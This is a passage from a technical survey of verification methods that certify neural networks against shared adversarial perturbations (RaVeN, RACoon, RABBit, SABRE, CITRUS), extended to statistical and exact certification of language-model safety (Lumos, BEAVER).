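The RACoon paper's main results table has no column for RaVeN, and the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. On a small IBP-trained CIFAR10 network, for example, RaVeN proved 37% with batches of 5 images at ε = 8/255, while RACoon proved 39% with batches of 10 at ε = 6/255. The underlying single-run verifiers also differ. Unlike RaVeN, RACoon as published handles only ReLU networks.

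RaVeN's triangles impose the lower bound αx for every slope α at once, so its MILP already implies any bound that RACoon could find by tuning the slopes. RaVeN also adds difference constraints. Its result is therefore at least as precise as RACoon's if both tools start from the same limits on each neuron and the solver has enough time. RACoon's advantage is that it solves a much smaller MILP.

The small network from the first section shows that the loss of precision can matter. When the shared change (−2, 2) is added to A = (14, 11) and B = (11, 14), all four ReLU inputs are negative (−1 and −11 for A, −7 and −2 for B), so every ReLU outputs zero. Both margins are zero, and both images count as correct.

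RACoon's bounds are negative at this point, whatever slopes it uses. The margin of A is 2·ReLU(x₃) − 2·ReLU(x₄). The lower line for ReLU(x₃) is at most 0 here, and the upper line for ReLU(x₄), which has no adjustable slope, is at 0.67. The bound for A is therefore at most −1.33, and the same calculation gives at most −6 for B. RACoon cannot rule out that this change makes the network misclassify both images, so its guaranteed accuracy for the pair is zero. RaVeN's difference constraints prove the correct value, one half.

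## Splitting into cases, training for the property, and the limit of scale

RACoon fails on the small network because it replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight lines. In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) avoid some of these replacements by splitting the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier splits an uncertain ReLU, whose input x can have either sign, into the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin in each case and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. Once every remaining case has a bound of zero or more, the property holds, because the cases together cover every allowed input.

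Splitting removes RACoon's false alarm at the shared change (−2, 2) on the small network, because both margins are exactly zero when all four ReLU inputs are negative. Four ReLUs give at most 16 cases, and a joint bound on each is enough to prove the correct accuracy of one half.

Larger networks have too many ReLUs to split them all. α,β-CROWN, the single-run verifier from the RaVeN comparison, greedily chooses a small subset to split and keeps linear bounds for the rest. In a case where x ≤ 0, it adds a term βx, with β ≥ 0, to the function it is minimising. The term is never positive in that case, so the minimum of the new function is still a valid lower bound. The tool tunes both β and the slopes by gradient ascent.

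### How RABBit splits several runs

RABBit has two ways of combining splitting with the link between runs, which Suresh and colleagues call strong bounding and strong branching.

Strong bounding tries to prove that no shared perturbation makes the network misclassify every image in a chosen subset. It places copies of the network side by side, splits ReLUs in any of the copies, and computes RACoon's joint bound for each case. Gradient ascent tunes the slopes, the weights on the runs and the new β terms together.

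Strong bounding gives tight bounds, but the number of cases multiplies across runs. With a total of 10,000 cases and four runs split equally, each run can be split into only 10 cases, because 10⁴ = 10,000. Splitting the runs separately would allow 2,500 cases for each.

Strong branching does split the runs separately. Every case then has its own linear bound, and thousands of these would make the final MILP too slow to solve. RABBit therefore fixes the coefficients L of a linear bound in advance and uses splitting only to raise its constant b. It looks for the highest b it can prove in

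margin(x + δ) ≥ L·(x + δ) + b, for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Suppose that in one case the verifier finds the bound L′·(x + δ) + b′. That case then guarantees a constant of

b′ + (L′ − L)·x − ε·Σⱼ |L′[j] − L[j]|.

The lowest of these values over all cases is a valid bound for the whole problem, so the MILP receives one improved bound, however many cases there were. This bound still reflects the link between runs because the coefficients L come from RACoon's joint tuning.

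The full algorithm combines the two methods:

1. Run RACoon and set aside the images it proves robust individually.
2. Apply strong branching to the nearest misses, up to 10 images for CIFAR10 and 24 for MNIST. This proves some of them robust outright.
3. Apply strong bounding to subsets of the nearest misses that remain, most promising first, until time runs out.
4. Update the MILP as results arrive and keep the best bound it returns.

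When strong bounding proves that no single perturbation can make the network misclassify every image in a subset, RABBit adds a constraint to the MILP that at least one image in the subset must count as correct. These constraints can be stronger together. For example, if no perturbation can make the network misclassify any two of three images at once, at least two of the three must be classified correctly.

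### What splitting adds

Suresh and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks with between 80,000 and 2.5 million parameters. For each network they averaged the proven worst-case UAP accuracy over 10 batches of 50 correctly classified images. Each method had at most 50 minutes per batch. The fifth column gives the best result from the single-run verifiers that split into cases, which were α,β-CROWN, MNBaB and GCP-CROWN.

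| Network and training | ε | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | Best single-run verifier | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall, standard | 1/255 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6% | 53.8% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall, SABR | 2/255 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall, CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 2/255 | 54.8% | 61.2% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
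| MNIST ConvSmall, standard | 0.07 | 60.6% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 58.4% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

RABBit proved the most on all nine networks, beating RACoon by 5 to 30 points. α,β-CROWN also beat RACoon on all nine, although it ignores the link between runs. With up to a minute per image, splitting each run separately proves more than linking the runs without splitting. RACoon's lead over its own baselines therefore holds only against verifiers that don't split, or when there is little time.

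When both kinds of verifier split the problem into cases, linking the runs adds 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single-run verifier. The smallest gain is 3 images in 500. The advantage does not seem to depend on the time limit. Suresh and colleagues plotted accuracy against time for three CIFAR10 networks, and RABBit stayed ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout the run on all three.

They compared RABBit with RaVeN only on batches of five images, because RaVeN scales poorly with the number of runs. On five networks, RABBit proved 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN. RaVeN matched RACoon or beat it by up to 3 points, as expected from its tighter constraints.

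RABBit is still incomplete. It may run out of time, and it never considers subsets outside its list of nearest misses.

### Splitting on the difference between runs

RABBit splits on the input of a ReLU in a single run. SABRE, a tool that Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, instead splits on the difference between two runs. It checks global robustness, which requires that a chosen output differ by at most δ for any two inputs in a given region that differ by at most ε in each entry.

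SABRE builds on RaVeN's difference bounds, which are loosest when a difference d can have either sign. It splits the problem into one case with d ≤ 0 and another with d ≥ 0, so RaVeN's tighter rules apply in both. For example, these rules force the two ReLU outputs to be equal when d = 0, which the mixed-sign rule does not.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, using networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), handwritten digits, CIFAR10 photographs and traffic signs. RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving more than half unsolved. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons, and the time limits ranged from 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem.

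They could not run RABBit itself, which handles a different property, so they adapted its strategy of splitting individual ReLUs. The adapted version solved 93 problems beyond RaVeN's 115. Its gap with SABRE was widest on the collision-avoidance networks, where SABRE solved 67 problems and the adapted version solved 12. On CIFAR10, the adapted version solved 28 and SABRE 23. SABRE's deficit there came from the smallest value of ε, where it solved 5 problems and the adapted version solved 16. At the largest value, SABRE led by 8 to 4.

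Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR10 network's many uncertain ReLUs and to the small differences between runs at low ε, which leave little to gain from splitting on the difference. They suggest mixing the two kinds of split but have not worked out when to use each. Their experiments provide no direct evidence about shared perturbations, where the difference between the inputs is fixed and only the perturbation varies.

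### Training against shared perturbations

A network that resists shared perturbations is easier to certify than one that does not, whichever verifier is used. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, introduced a training method for this purpose, CITRUS. Ordinary certified training assumes that an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image, and it minimises the average of the worst losses. CITRUS aims for the smallest average loss under the worst single perturbation:

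minimise over the weights: max over u with ‖u‖∞ ≤ ε of the average loss on x + u.

Computing this maximum exactly is impractical, so Xu and Singh derive upper limits for it. Let E(k) be the average, over all images, of the worst loss that any perturbation within ε can cause, counting only perturbations that break at least k images. Suppose the most damaging perturbation breaks κ images. Then

worst shared loss ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1).

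The first inequality holds because the most damaging perturbation is one of those that break at least κ images. The others hold because lowering k admits more perturbations, which can only raise the worst loss. E(1) is close to the goal of ordinary certified training. E(κ) would be the tightest limit, but κ is unknown, so Xu and Singh use k = 2.

A perturbation that breaks both a given image and some other image must be among those that break the other image. It is therefore enough to train each image against perturbations found for the others. For each batch, CITRUS does the following:

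1. Attack each image xⱼ separately to find a damaging perturbation vⱼ.
2. For every pair of different images, add vⱼ to xᵢ and draw a small box of radius τ around the result.
3. Bound the loss over each box, add up these losses, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The bounds in step 3 come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size.

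CITRUS is designed to omit the box around xᵢ + vᵢ, where vᵢ is the attack computed for image xᵢ. When Xu and Singh added this box back for CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified UAP accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

A low training loss does not guarantee robustness, because the boxes cover only small parts of the allowed range, around perturbations that an attack found. The finished network therefore still needs a verifier. Xu and Singh used an incomplete relational verifier on sets of five test images and averaged the results. The table compares CITRUS with SABR and TAPS, two earlier certified training methods. Each cell gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then certified UAP accuracy.

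| Dataset | ε | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.2% / 98.4% | 99.2% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 98.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8% / 95.4% | 98.5% / 95.2% | 99.0% / 95.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 79.2% / 65.4% | 79.8% / 66.6% | 83.5% / 67.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 52.4% / 41.6% | 52.8% / 40.9% | 63.1% / 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.9% / 21.5% | 29.0% / 24.7% | 35.6% / 26.3% |

The main benefit is accuracy on unperturbed images, which rose by 10 points on CIFAR10 at the larger ε. Certified UAP accuracy changed little, rising by at most 1.6 points and falling by at most 1.7.

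Networks trained adversarially against shared perturbations classified about 95% of unperturbed CIFAR10 images correctly, but their certified UAP accuracy was at most 1.5% at ε = 8/255. The certified figure may be low partly because the verifier is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove robustness that holds.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. On the small MNIST networks at ε = 0.15, RACoon certified 45.8% accuracy for the SABR-trained network and 44.6% for the CITRUS-trained one. RABBit certified 63.4% for the SABR-trained network and 74.6% for the CITRUS-trained one, which reversed their order. A ranking of training methods based on a weak verifier may therefore be wrong.

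Xu and Singh also warn that CITRUS could give users a false sense of security wherever an attacker can tailor a perturbation to each input.

### Networks too large to analyse

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that no deterministic verifier, including theirs, scales to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet. Their largest network has 2.5 million parameters. Singh's group has since tested language models, including open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, or 1,600 to 28,000 times as many.

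In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), including Singh, point to three obstacles besides size: bounds on such models become very imprecise, the developers of proprietary models don't release the weights, and new architectures appear too quickly for anyone to build a verifier for each. They also consider some failures inevitable among so many possible prompts, so they think proving that a model never fails is the wrong goal and propose certifying how often it behaves well instead.

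Such a certificate comes from sampling. The user defines a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, and counts the acceptable responses. A standard statistical method, Clopper–Pearson, then gives an interval for the true probability of an acceptable response, usually with 95% confidence. Lumos is a programming language for defining these distributions. It represents possible scenarios as a graph and builds prompts from randomly chosen parts of it.

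The approach can also handle relational properties. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 method for certifying counterfactual fairness, which requires that a model's responses show no bias when prompts differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The method adds random jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) to the prompts and estimates how often the responses remain unbiased.

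These certificates are much weaker than the proofs that RaVeN or RABBit produces. If all 50 sampled prompts get acceptable responses, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 92.9% to 100%. With 1,000 successes out of 1,000, it starts at 99.6%, so as many as one prompt in 270 could still fail. An attacker would search for those failures, whereas a proof about shared perturbations covers the worst perturbation within ε. The certificate also applies only to the chosen distribution, and the interval can miss the true rate 5% of the time.

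Sampling is better suited to exposing common failures. With Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues certified that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain.

### Exact bounds for a single prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, including Banerjee and Singh, brought branch and bound to language models in *BEAVER* (2025). A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and BEAVER bounds the total probability of the responses that pass a given check, such as a test for insecure code.

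The interval starts as 0 to 1. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable partial response and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When a response is complete, BEAVER applies the check. If responses with a total probability of 0.6 have passed and others totaling 0.1 have failed, the true value lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration can resolve all responses above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

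The BEAVER evaluation covered five open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and tested them for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. A prompt counts as risky when the probability of a bad response exceeds a set threshold. Compared with a sampling-based verifier, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with fewer runs of the model.

Proving that a prompt is safe is harder than proving that it is risky. If the threshold is 1%, finding bad responses with a total probability just over 1% is enough to prove a risk, but a proof of safety must account for 99% of the probability. This is presumably even harder when responses are long, because the probability is spread over many more possible responses.

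BEAVER can handle large models because it never approximates the inside of the network. It runs the model on one exact prompt, so its proof does not cover even a slightly reworded prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample them and compute a statistical interval, much as Banerjee and Singh extended RACoon's certificates from k images to a whole distribution. For every model and task, Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a distribution of adversarial contexts was risky.

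Singh continues to argue that formal methods can work for the largest models. In the abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a keynote given at the PLDI conference on 15 June 2026, Singh (2026) disputes the view that these methods are "too rigid, complex, or unscalable". The abstract describes certifying safety properties, steering a model's output with formal rules, and building agents that provably obey constraints.

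In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong contributor calls applying formal methods to "the learned component itself" a nonstarter. The post's main example is Compact Proofs, a project whose proofs about toy transformers needed compute that grew almost with the cube of the model's width. The objection fits the published limits of RaVeN, RACoon and RABBit. It is weaker against BEAVER and Lumos, which run the model without reasoning about its weights.
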